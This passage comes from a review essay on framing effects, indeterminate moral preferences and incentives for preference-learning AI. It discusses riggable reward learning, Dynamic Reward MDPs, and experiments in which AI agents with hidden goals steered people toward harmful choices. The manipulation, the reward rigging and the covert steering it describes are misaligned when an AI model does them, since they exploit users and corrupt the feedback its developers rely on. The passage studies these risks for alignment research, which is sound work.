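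The same idea applies to attitudes. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* represents an uncertain person by a set of probability functions instead of one. An action is determinately permissible if every function in the set permits it and determinately impermissible if none does. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible.

On this definition, a moral verdict is determinately Ana's if it is supported by every complete set of standards that agrees with everything she firmly holds, and determinately not hers if none of these sets supports it. If some sets support it and others don't, it is indeterminate whether the verdict is hers.

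To apply this to the triage policy, suppose that the hospital's only alternative is to divide the staff's time among all six patients. Nobody would be turned away, but more than one patient would die. Ana is sure that saving one extra life would not justify turning someone away, and that saving four would. Nothing about her settles the matter for two or three. One can then make her standards precise in three ways, by requiring the policy to save at least two, three or four extra lives:

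| Deaths if staff treat all six | Extra lives the policy saves | At least two required | At least three required | At least four required | Ana's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Determinately against |
| 3 | 2 | Approve | Reject | Reject | Indeterminate |
| 4 | 3 | Approve | Approve | Reject | Indeterminate |
| 5 | 4 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Determinately in favour |

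Ana's verdict is indeterminate in only two of these four cases. Many of her other verdicts are also determinate, such as her preference, on all three versions of her standards, for a policy that saves more lives and turns away no more people. In the two unsettled cases, a system that picks a frame chooses between verdicts that her standards allow. But if a frame gets her to approve of turning someone away to save one extra life, it has led her to a verdict that is determinately not hers.

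A forced choice can hide the difference between settled and unsettled cases. However we make Ana's standards precise, she either approves of the policy or rejects it, so it is true that she does one or the other, even when it is indeterminate which. If the AI insists on a yes or a no, she will give one, and the record will look the same as if she had been sure.

The definition depends on an accurate list of what Ana firmly holds. Making that list requires asking her questions, and her answers may also depend on the frame. The list's boundary may itself be vague, since it may be unclear whether she is sure about four lives. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) compares supervaluationism with fuzzy set theory, in which statements can be true to a degree. On a fuzzy account, the statement that Ana approves might become gradually truer as the number of extra lives rises, with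 no sudden step between two and four. Other philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If the same goes for preferences, Ana has a verdict in every case, but a verdict that nobody could find would be of little use for correcting an AI system.

### Tests that could separate the readings

The readings make different predictions about what Ana will do if someone asks her again or shows her both descriptions:

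| Reading | Same frame some weeks later | Both frames together |
|---|---|---|
| A frame distorts her true preference | Same verdict | Ideally she settles on one verdict, whatever the order |
| She has no attitude | Either verdict | She picks arbitrarily or says she has no opinion |
| She constructs a preference, and her standards allow both verdicts | Usually the same verdict | She may settle on either, depending on how she makes the comparison |
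| The frame gives her information or a reason | Same verdict | She stands by the difference, or sees reasons on both sides |

Asking people the same question twice mainly tests whether they have an attitude at all. In *How stable are moral judgments*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which one person must die to save five, then asked again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of verdicts moved from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Almost half of the participants (46%) never switched sides. If people with no attitude answered by tossing a coin, they would switch half the time, so at most about 28% of the verdicts could have been coin tosses. This rough figure ignores the neutral answer in the middle of the scale, but it suggests that most people had some attitude to these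 cases.

Most of the verdicts that did change don't seem to have changed for a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked again a week later, and people who had already changed their verdict on a dilemma were more likely to change it again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases accounted for only about 19% of the changes. But we can't tell by repeating the question whether Ana's frame distorts a true preference or helps her construct one, because she would probably give the same answer to the same description either way.

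Two papers found that reflection did not reduce framing effects, as it might if framing distorted a true preference. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave people one version of each of several decision problems and asked half of the people to justify their choices. Framing affected those who gave justifications as much as those who didn't, and it affected people who enjoy hard thinking as much as people who don't. Having to pause before answering didn't help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers either. One explanation is that there was no true preference for reflection to uncover. Another is that people reflect within the frame they have been given. Someone who has read only about deaths will look for reasons that concern deaths, and may never think of the same outcomes in terms of lives saved.

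Showing people both versions avoids this problem. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) had 31 students answer nine pairs of problems, with the two versions of each pair kept apart. She then showed them the versions side by side and asked whether people should treat them the same way. On Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% thought the answers should differ. Frisch calls this a true framing effect. In another pair, a player develops a painful tennis elbow after paying $300 for a club membership in one version, but has made no such payment in the other. The two versions led 77% of the students to give different answers about how often they would play, and most thought the payment should make a difference, although under standard economic theory it should not. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect,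 because the students did not regard the two situations as equivalent.

Frisch's comparison is good at identifying people who see the change as reasonable. By subtraction, at least 55% of the students gave different answers to the disease problem without thinking the difference was justified. But some of them may just have been answering erratically. In a pair about petrol prices where the wording had no overall effect, 23% gave different answers, and none of them thought the difference was justified.

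Her test is less helpful for deciding whether a preference is distorted or indeterminate. Students who said that both versions deserve the same answer did not say which answer that was. Frisch asks which version reveals the true preference but leaves the question open. An experimenter could investigate this by having Ana read both descriptions and give a single verdict, then checking whether people like her reach the same verdict whichever description comes first. Even then, seeing the cases side by side could influence the verdict, as it reversed people's rankings in the studies by Sager and colleagues.

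### Sorting the ratings that train AI

Ghafouri and colleagues propose using tests like these to sort ratings of AI output into four categories. A *non-attitude* contains no information about the rater's values, and developers should drop it or give it less weight. A *constructed preference* contains some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and try to ask better questions. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless rater. A *genuine preference* is suitable for training. Developers would check whether raters are consistent over time and across different wordings, different orders and different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues take inconsistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and inconsistency across wordings as a sign of constructed preferences.

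Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which a person had given identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a person rated an AI's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

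These proportions don't show how common each category is among ratings in general, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. The repetition test couldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, since all the cases had failed it. Ghafouri and colleagues separated them by content instead, reasoning that a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, whereas a question about a role model does. That is sensible, but it relies on the researchers' judgment of what could matter to a rater.

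Consistency checks also miss raters who understand the question differently from how the developer meant it. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test. Conversely, a rater may have a true preference that the wording distorts. Her answers would then vary with the wording, and the procedure would probably classify her preference as constructed. The categories can help developers decide how far to trust a rating, but they can't establish that a person has no view of her own.

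### Why the tests can't prove indeterminacy

If Ana gives the same answer each time she hears the same description, still gives opposite answers to the two descriptions after careful thought, and can't settle on one verdict when she sees them together, that is evidence that her preference is indeterminate. A distortion would be more likely to disappear when she thought carefully or saw both descriptions. Suppose, for illustration, that this pattern appears in 90% of cases where the preference is indeterminate and 30% of cases where a frame distorts a true preference. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of indeterminacy at 75%.

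The remaining 25% matters because a bias can persist even when people know about it. In some visual illusions, one line still looks longer than another after you have measured both and found them equal. Nobody can measure Ana's preferences that way, so a bias that survived every test would look just like indeterminacy.

Even if Ana settles on one verdict after seeing both descriptions, that is only weak evidence that she had a preference at the start. She may have discovered what she thought all along, or she may have made up her mind during the test. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The paper concludes that asking people for their preferences intervenes in how those preferences form.

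In hard dilemmas like Ana's, it seems most plausible that people construct a preference between conflicting values. Most people's verdicts are too stable over time for them to have no attitude, and at least in the disease problem, few people defend answering differently under the two frames. People may still have a hidden true preference, but these experiments haven't found one.

### What each reading means for manipulation

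If a frame distorts Ana's true preference, a developer who wants to correct the bias can sensibly ask which verdict she would give without the distortion, though the answer may be hard to find. A system that deliberately chose the distorting frame would be exploiting a mistake.

If Ana has no attitude, the accurate record is that she has no opinion. A system that reports her approval, whichever description it used, hands the hospital a mandate she never gave. One simple part of the remedy is to let her say that she doesn't know.

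If Ana reasonably takes the wording as information, the system can mislead her without stating anything false. She may infer from "saves" that whoever is describing the policy knows the hospital and thinks well of what it does. If the system uses the word only because it tends to win approval, her inference is wrong, and she can object to this even if she had no prior view of the policy. Some people can protect themselves. Holmes and colleagues found that the wording had less effect on people who recognised its influence, though only when it invoked a stereotype they might want to reject. If each description brings out a real reason, a system that gives Ana only one description shows her only half of the problem. It can give her both, but she may then be as torn as Sartre's student.

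If Ana constructs her preference and her standards allow both verdicts, she has no earlier verdict that correcting for bias could recover. Replacing "saves" with "abandons", or giving her both descriptions in some order, would not bring her closer to one. The system can still be wrong about the verdicts her standards do determine, and it can be wrong by reporting an unsettled answer as settled. To describe her accurately, it would have to record that she approved the policy under one description and would have rejected it under the other.

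## Why would a system that learns preferences favour one frame over another?

When Ana's standards allow both verdicts, a system that describes the triage policy to her can elicit either one without misreporting her views. That alone gives it no reason to favour one description, but training can. If the system scores better when people approve, it scores better by using the description that wins approval.

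*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the problem to a conflict between learning and acting. An agent that learns its values from people must act on its current values while it learns, and those values can give it an incentive to manipulate what it learns next. Developers usually avoid this by first learning a reward function (the rule that scores outcomes) and then training a system to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns the reward function and maximises it at the same time. People's feedback then determines what counts as success, so the agent can raise its score by changing the feedback. In one example, an algorithm nominally asks a user for a secret password but gains by telling them what it is, because its reward depends indirectly on the user entering the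 right one.

### The child who chooses which parent to ask

In their main example, a child is torn between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent recommends. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so the child scores 10 with it and only 1 with the doctor goal. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

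| What the child believes | Chance the mother says "banker" | Chance the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

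A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the expected result, and *unriggable* if they can't. The bottom row shows a riggable process, in which the child picks a career by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts outside the learner's control. The learner's actions can reveal those facts but can't change them. In symbols, there must be some fixed P(goal | world) for which

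P(goal | what the learner has seen) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | what the learner has seen),

where the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. In the top row, the parents already agree, and asking either one shows the child which world it is in.

The middle row fails this test. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of the banker goal, which is possible only if P(banker | this family) is 1. Asking the father makes the child certain of the doctor goal, which requires that probability to be 0. The child can't take advantage of this without knowing which parent would say what, but the answer still depends on whom the child asks.

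Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, and someone who checked only the averages would not notice a reversal. But the agent will always reverse the goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

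A riggable process can also make an agent accept a certain loss. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available by asking the father. In a simulated version of the example, an agent that could predict that both parents would say "doctor" learned to ask neither of them and went straight for the money. Without an answer, its learning process treated the two goals as equally likely, which gave it a nominal score of 4.9, although its score by the doctor goal was −0.1.

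### The same choice with frames

Frames can have the same role as the parents. Suppose an AI system runs the hospital's triage. Each day it asks one member of the public about the policy and works towards the goal the answer implies. If the person approves, the system only has to continue the policy, and it scores 10. If the person rejects the policy, the system has to find a way to treat all six patients with the same staff, which it mostly fails to do, so it scores 1.

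Of the people it might ask, 40% approve under either description and 40% reject under either. The other 20% approve only when they read that the policy saves five. The average daily score is then:

- with the "saves five" frame, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4
- with the "abandons one" frame, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6

People who answer the same way under both frames contribute equally to both averages, so all of the 1.8-point gap comes from the 20% whose answers depend on the frame. Each of those people yields 10 points a day under one frame and 1 under the other, so the gain from choosing the better frame is 9 times the frame-dependent share. If an ordinary change of wording changes 10 to 20 verdicts in 100, as the experiments on hard moral cases suggest, the gain is between 0.9 and 1.8 points a day.

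The system would therefore use its favoured frame even if doing so were somewhat wasteful. If the "saves five" description took extra staff time that lowered the score by a point under either goal, the system would still average 5.4 points with it, compared with 4.6 with the other description. If the hospital polled a large group and followed the majority, the choice of frame would determine whether 60% voted for the policy or against it, and the gain would rise to the full 9 points.

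A developer could remove the gain by rescaling the arbitrary scores of 10 and 1 so that the system did equally well under either goal. But the developer would need to know in advance how well the system could do under each goal, and a staff shortage that made one of them harder would bring the gain back. Rescaling also leaves the process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the rewards can be reassigned so that the best policy leads to a guaranteed loss by the standard of every goal the system might learn.

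### Better knowledge of people creates the gain

A system that doesn't know which frame wins approval gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Suppose it is equally likely that the 20% approve only under "saves five" or only under "abandons one". Either frame then has an expected score of 5.5, halfway between 6.4 and 4.6. Similarly, the child who knows nothing about the parents has no reason to ask one of them first.

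This protection doesn't last long once the system gets feedback. If the system uses "saves five" on the first day and the person approves, the chance that this is the effective frame rises from 50% to 60%. If the person rejects the policy, the chance falls to 40%, and the system does better by switching to the other frame. Either way, the expected score on the second day is 5.68. A single answer therefore provides a fifth of the possible gain, and with enough answers the average score approaches 6.4.

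A system can score higher if it knows how each person responds than if it knows only the average. Suppose that half of the frame-dependent people approve only under "saves five" and the other half only under "abandons one". Each frame would then get approval from half of everyone asked, so a system that used one frame for everybody would score 5.5. A system that could tell the two groups apart would give each group the frame it approves under and score 6.4.

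Developers have good reason to want a system to model people accurately, since it needs such a model to work out what people want. In this example, the same accuracy makes the learning process riggable.

### What would an uninfluenceable process track?

An obvious remedy is to make the learning process uninfluenceable. This is easy for the 80% of people who give the same answer under both frames, because the system only has to record that answer. For the rest, taking answers at face value leads to the same contradiction as in the family whose parents disagree. If a person approves under "saves five" but rejects under "abandons one", the two answers cannot both reveal the same preference.

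The developer's options depend on why people's preferences change with the frame. If people have a true preference that one frame distorts, the learning process could track that preference. If their preference is indeterminate, there is no fact to track, and the developer has to stipulate an answer, such as counting these people as approving, as rejecting, or as half of each, or using whatever they would have said if the system had never existed.

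Each of these rules can make the process uninfluenceable, but the results differ. If the developer counts the 20% as approving, the system averages 6.4 whichever frame it uses. If the developer counts them as rejecting, it averages 4.6, and if the developer splits them evenly, it averages 5.5. The developer's choice can therefore move the average by 1.8 points, as much as the frame did. But the developer makes this choice once and in the open, and the system no longer gains by making it itself. This is a real improvement, though it doesn't reveal what the 20% think.

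This step can be easy to miss in the mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected results. For the child who knows nothing about the parents, their construction gives each family that disagrees half the banker goal plus half the doctor goal. To balance this, it gives a family that agrees on banking one and a half times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal. No parent recommended either mixture. The construction shows that one can always define a suitable "fact", but it doesn't show that the fact was already there.

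In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post by Armstrong, one commenter argues that a person's values are already implicit in the way their brain works. On this view, several interpretations may fit, but some are more natural, and a preference for simplicity should pick out the right one. Another commenter finds this plausible for everyday values, such as having a nice time now, but doubts that people start out with detailed enough preferences about the distant future. Simplicity might well favour one verdict for Ana, but unless she accepts it as a way of settling her own conflicts, using it is one more stipulation.

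Letting the system choose frames that people would endorse doesn't help either. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* proposes this approach, and the reply is that choosing how to do it amounts to choosing among people's values.

### When the system's actions change the person

The cases so far involve people who answer only one question. When people keep using a system, they continue to judge it while it influences how they judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (Dynamic Reward MDP).

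An ordinary MDP, the standard model of reinforcement learning, has a set of states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward MDP adds the states of mind a person can be in, each with its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues include in a state of mind anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. A frame that made Ana think of the untreated patient would therefore count as changing her state of mind, even if the effect lasted only a minute.

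Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Showing them to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his natural state. No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so the developer has to decide which Bob's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Three of them matter most here:

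- *Real-time reward* adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, in whatever state of mind he is in at the time.
- *Final reward* scores every step by the standards Bob ends up with.
- *Myopic reward* counts only the next step, scored by Bob as he is now.

For an interaction of three steps that starts with Bob in his natural state, the totals are:

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
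|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Myopic reward (next step only) | 10 | −100 |

Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracies scores −100 at first but gains reward in later steps. Over two steps it totals 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. From three steps on it scores higher than doing nothing, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Under final reward, Bob's initial objection no longer counts once he has changed, so influencing him is best even when there is only one step.

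Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that the scores of his two selves can be compared and added together, which philosophers dispute. They also give an example where real-time reward goes against what both selves prefer. One self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the other scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both would rather the system did nothing, but the second self gives higher scores to everything, so the system gains by bringing that self about and keeping it in place.

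An incentive to influence someone isn't necessarily bad. In an example mathematically identical to Bob's, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired, but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Many people would still think better of the trainer than of the system that converts Bob. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes training that rewards actions against users' true preferences as a failure of alignment. That criterion is harder to apply to people whose standards allow both verdicts, because they have no true preference to go against.

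### Long horizons and short ones

A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal in a broad class of cases. The theorem covers a person with two possible states of mind, where the system's influence is predictable and permanent. If the best long-run average reward after influencing the person is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average without doing so, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy influences the person. This is because the system gives up reward only once to bring about the change, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the advantage continues at every step.

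The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar while it continues. Most framing effects are probably more like Bob's change than a permanent one. A system that benefits from Ana's approval might have to say "saves five" every time the subject comes up, but that takes very little effort.

Keeping horizons short helps in some ways, but it doesn't always prevent harmful influence. A system can't learn a twenty-step strategy if it is trained to maximise reward over only five steps, and it has less time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing someone. Myopic reward therefore protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system scores 100 by keeping him one.

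But some influence is rewarded immediately, and a short horizon makes this worse by leaving out the later harm. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons. Framing works as quickly as clickbait, since a description can change a verdict within a single reply. Unlike Bob's conversion, it doesn't require an unpleasant first step that a system with a short horizon would learn to avoid.

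A system may also optimise over a longer period than it appears to. Suppose a video service makes one recommendation at a time, choosing the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. It then retrains its predictions on what users did and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, these updates lead towards the same behaviour as training with a long horizon. They add that real services don't follow this process so neatly, and that nobody has yet studied how much this limits the effect.

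### Where RLHF fits

Carroll and colleagues interpret RLHF as similar to final reward. A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens, and each token can be treated as a step that may shift what the annotator thinks. The annotator judges the whole response only after reading it, in whatever state of mind it has produced. They argue that, without special measures, training may favour whatever gets the response chosen, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information.

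They acknowledge that this stretches the idea of changing preferences, and that it assumes annotators begin each comparison in roughly the same state of mind. If one treats a whole response as a single step instead, the same training looks myopic. The choice of interpretation matters little for framing, because either way the annotator reads the description before giving the rating, and the description can affect the rating.

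The incentive differs slightly from the one in the triage example because annotators rate the response, not the hospital's policy. The model is rewarded when they find its answer convincing, not simply because they approve of the policy. A response that recommends the policy will probably do better if it focuses on the five people saved, and one that opposes it will probably do better if it focuses on the patient left to die. Training would then favour whichever frame suits the model's conclusion, even if no verdict is easier to satisfy than another. The effect could be weak, or even reversed, if annotators notice one-sided descriptions and mark them down.

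### No intention is needed

A system can favour one frame without planning to manipulate anyone. On Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with doing nothing, even if the change is a side effect. They give the example of a system that scores points only for acting as randomly as possible. Its score has nothing to do with the person, but if random behaviour happens to change what the person wants, optimising for randomness will still cause that change. Similarly, a system trained only to sound cheerful would tend to say that the triage policy saves five people. It would win more approval for the policy than a gloomier system, even though nobody had rewarded it for approval.

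Some other researchers use a narrower definition, on which an incentive exists only if the system could raise its score by controlling the person's reward function directly. That definition is more useful for predicting which systems will search for new ways to influence people, and the broader one for predicting what will happen to those people. Kanwal and Tran say that a system can alter what people want either on purpose or as a by-product. In their example, a recommender system that aims at immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, stimulating content, and its users may gradually lose patience with anything longer.

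### Does it help to learn first and act later?

Developers don't have to let a system choose its own questions. They can write one question, put it to every annotator, train a reward model on the answers and then freeze it. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope to explain why this helps. An agent whose task is to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but an agent whose task is to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now can write the note itself.

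The reply largely solves the problem in the triage example, because a system that starts training after the answers have been collected can't get an easier goal by asking about the policy differently. But the developer still has to word the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared paths, and only the wording of the question varied. The neutral version asked "Which path do you prefer?" Other versions steered people towards judging paths either by the total reward collected along the way or by how far each path fell short of the best choices available. When the learning method assumed the same rule as the question, training on the steered answers produced near-optimal behaviour more often than training on the neutral ones. The steered questions arguably asked for something different, so this isn't a pure framing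 effect, but it shows that developers can improve the results by choosing the wording, and so have their own incentive to choose it.

Even if every annotator sees the same instruction to pick the better response, the framing can still vary because the descriptions are in the responses. If annotators favour responses that talk about lives saved, the reward model will learn to score such responses highly, and freezing it preserves that tendency. The system trained on it can no longer influence the annotators, but it can still learn the framing that appealed to them and use it on everyone else. How well that framing works on users depends on how closely those users resemble the annotators.

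A frozen reward model has another drawback when people's views can change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and then maximises it over many conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model periodically might not help, because by then Charlie may sincerely ask for more of the same. Retraining also links learning to acting again, since the new ratings come from people the system has already influenced.

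The reply is weakest for an assistant that asks users what they want and then acts on the answer. It learns and acts in the same conversation, and it words the question itself. Whether it has an incentive to favour one wording depends on its training. If developers scored it only on single responses to fixed prompts, it has had no chance to learn that some questions lead to easier tasks. If they scored it on the outcomes of whole conversations, including users' satisfaction at the end, it is in much the same position as the child choosing a parent.

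Developers can't remove this last problem by settling everything beforehand, because they also want people to be able to correct a system that has learned the wrong thing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, developers would have to specify in advance exactly what counts as asking someone and, for people like Ana, which answer to count as hers.

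## Have AI systems been shown to steer people's judgments through framing?

Experiments leave little doubt that AI systems can change people's choices and beliefs, but there is much less evidence that they can do it by framing alone, with the facts unchanged. Most experiments on moral questions test advice, which adds a recommendation and arguments to the facts of the case.

### Conversations with a hidden goal

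Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk through decisions with one of three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario gave an imaginary user four options, one designed to be best and three designed to be harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

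One agent was neutral and tried to serve the user's interests. A manipulative agent had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the best one. The third agent had the same goal and also a list of psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral agent, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one that had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the effect size it reports fits the lower pair.)

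These effects are substantial, with values of 0.64 to 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. A value of 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. Few participants seem to have noticed the steering. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the one with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them about it directly.

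The experiment doesn't isolate framing, because the agents were free to say whatever worked. The agent with tactics made up information in 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants made them on behalf of someone else.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger evaluation by Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. Some then talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. The other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group instead read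 cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants could put money behind their views by donating part of a bonus to a campaign, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The table shows how many people who had started on the other side changed sides, and how many of all participants committed money. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios, which divide the odds of the outcome with the AI by the odds with the cards:

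| Outcome | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Changed sides on the funds | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Changed sides on the supplements | 46% | 41% (0.79, not significant) | 55% (1.42) |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% (1.25, not significant) | 15% (1.25, not significant) |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
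| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% (1.02, not significant) | 11% (1.16, not significant) |

The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health. People who already leaned toward the AI's position on a supplement were less likely to strengthen their preference after talking to the AI that had only a goal than after reading the cards. On public policy, about 40% of people were willing to sign a petition after talking to either AI, compared with 34% after reading the cards, but they were not significantly more willing to donate.

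On policy, the model told to use manipulative tactics was about as persuasive as the one that wasn't, although an AI judge found such tactics in 30.3% of its replies and 8.8% of the other's. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less persuasion. But because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures only how much more persuasive a conversation is than a short text. It doesn't measure the whole effect of one-sided persuasion or the part due to framing.

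How often a model manipulates in one task may be a poor guide to how often it does so in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding compared six models on tasks such as bargaining, debate and sales in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a poster at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of tasks had negative scores. Each score is very uncertain because there were only six models, but the average should have been well above zero if some models were more manipulative than others across tasks. A developer who found that a model didn't manipulate customers would therefore have little reason to expect the same when it described a triage policy.

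### Did the facts or the framing do the work?

The largest recent persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems persuade people with facts. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the richness of facts in the AI's replies mattered most, more than the model's size or how far it tailored its messages to the person. In experiments in the US, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

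A persuader still chooses which facts to present, so these systems may have benefited from selective framing. But when both descriptions of a case contain the same facts, as in Ana's triage case, the system can't use the method that seems to have worked best. So we can't use the effect of a persuasive conversation to estimate the effect of a change of frame.

Current models may tend to reinterpret facts rather than flatly deny them. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models an objective in each of 1,000 scenarios and had them talk to GPT-4o, which played the user. An AI judge scored the conversations for 15 manipulative tactics on a scale from 0 to 10. Outright denial of facts never appeared, while obscuring the issue and reshaping how the user saw it each averaged between 2 and 3. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes open denial but not subtler methods.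 If so, training a model to be truthful might make it rely more on framing. Testing whether the subtler methods work would require real people. The simulated user was more likely to give way when a model did more to reshape the user's view, but not when it did more to obscure the issue.

### Learning what works on people

In the experiments with hidden goals, researchers told the AI which way to steer people. AI systems can also learn by themselves how to steer people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed an early method for this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained one neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second system to steer the first. The second system also steered real people when they tested it on them.

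In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The system had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each side but controlled when. It tended to place rewards on the target side when people were likely to choose that side, and to place the other side's rewards when people were unlikely to see them. The 157 participants chose the target side 70% of the time. The system changed which rewards people experienced from each side, rather than reframing the same information.

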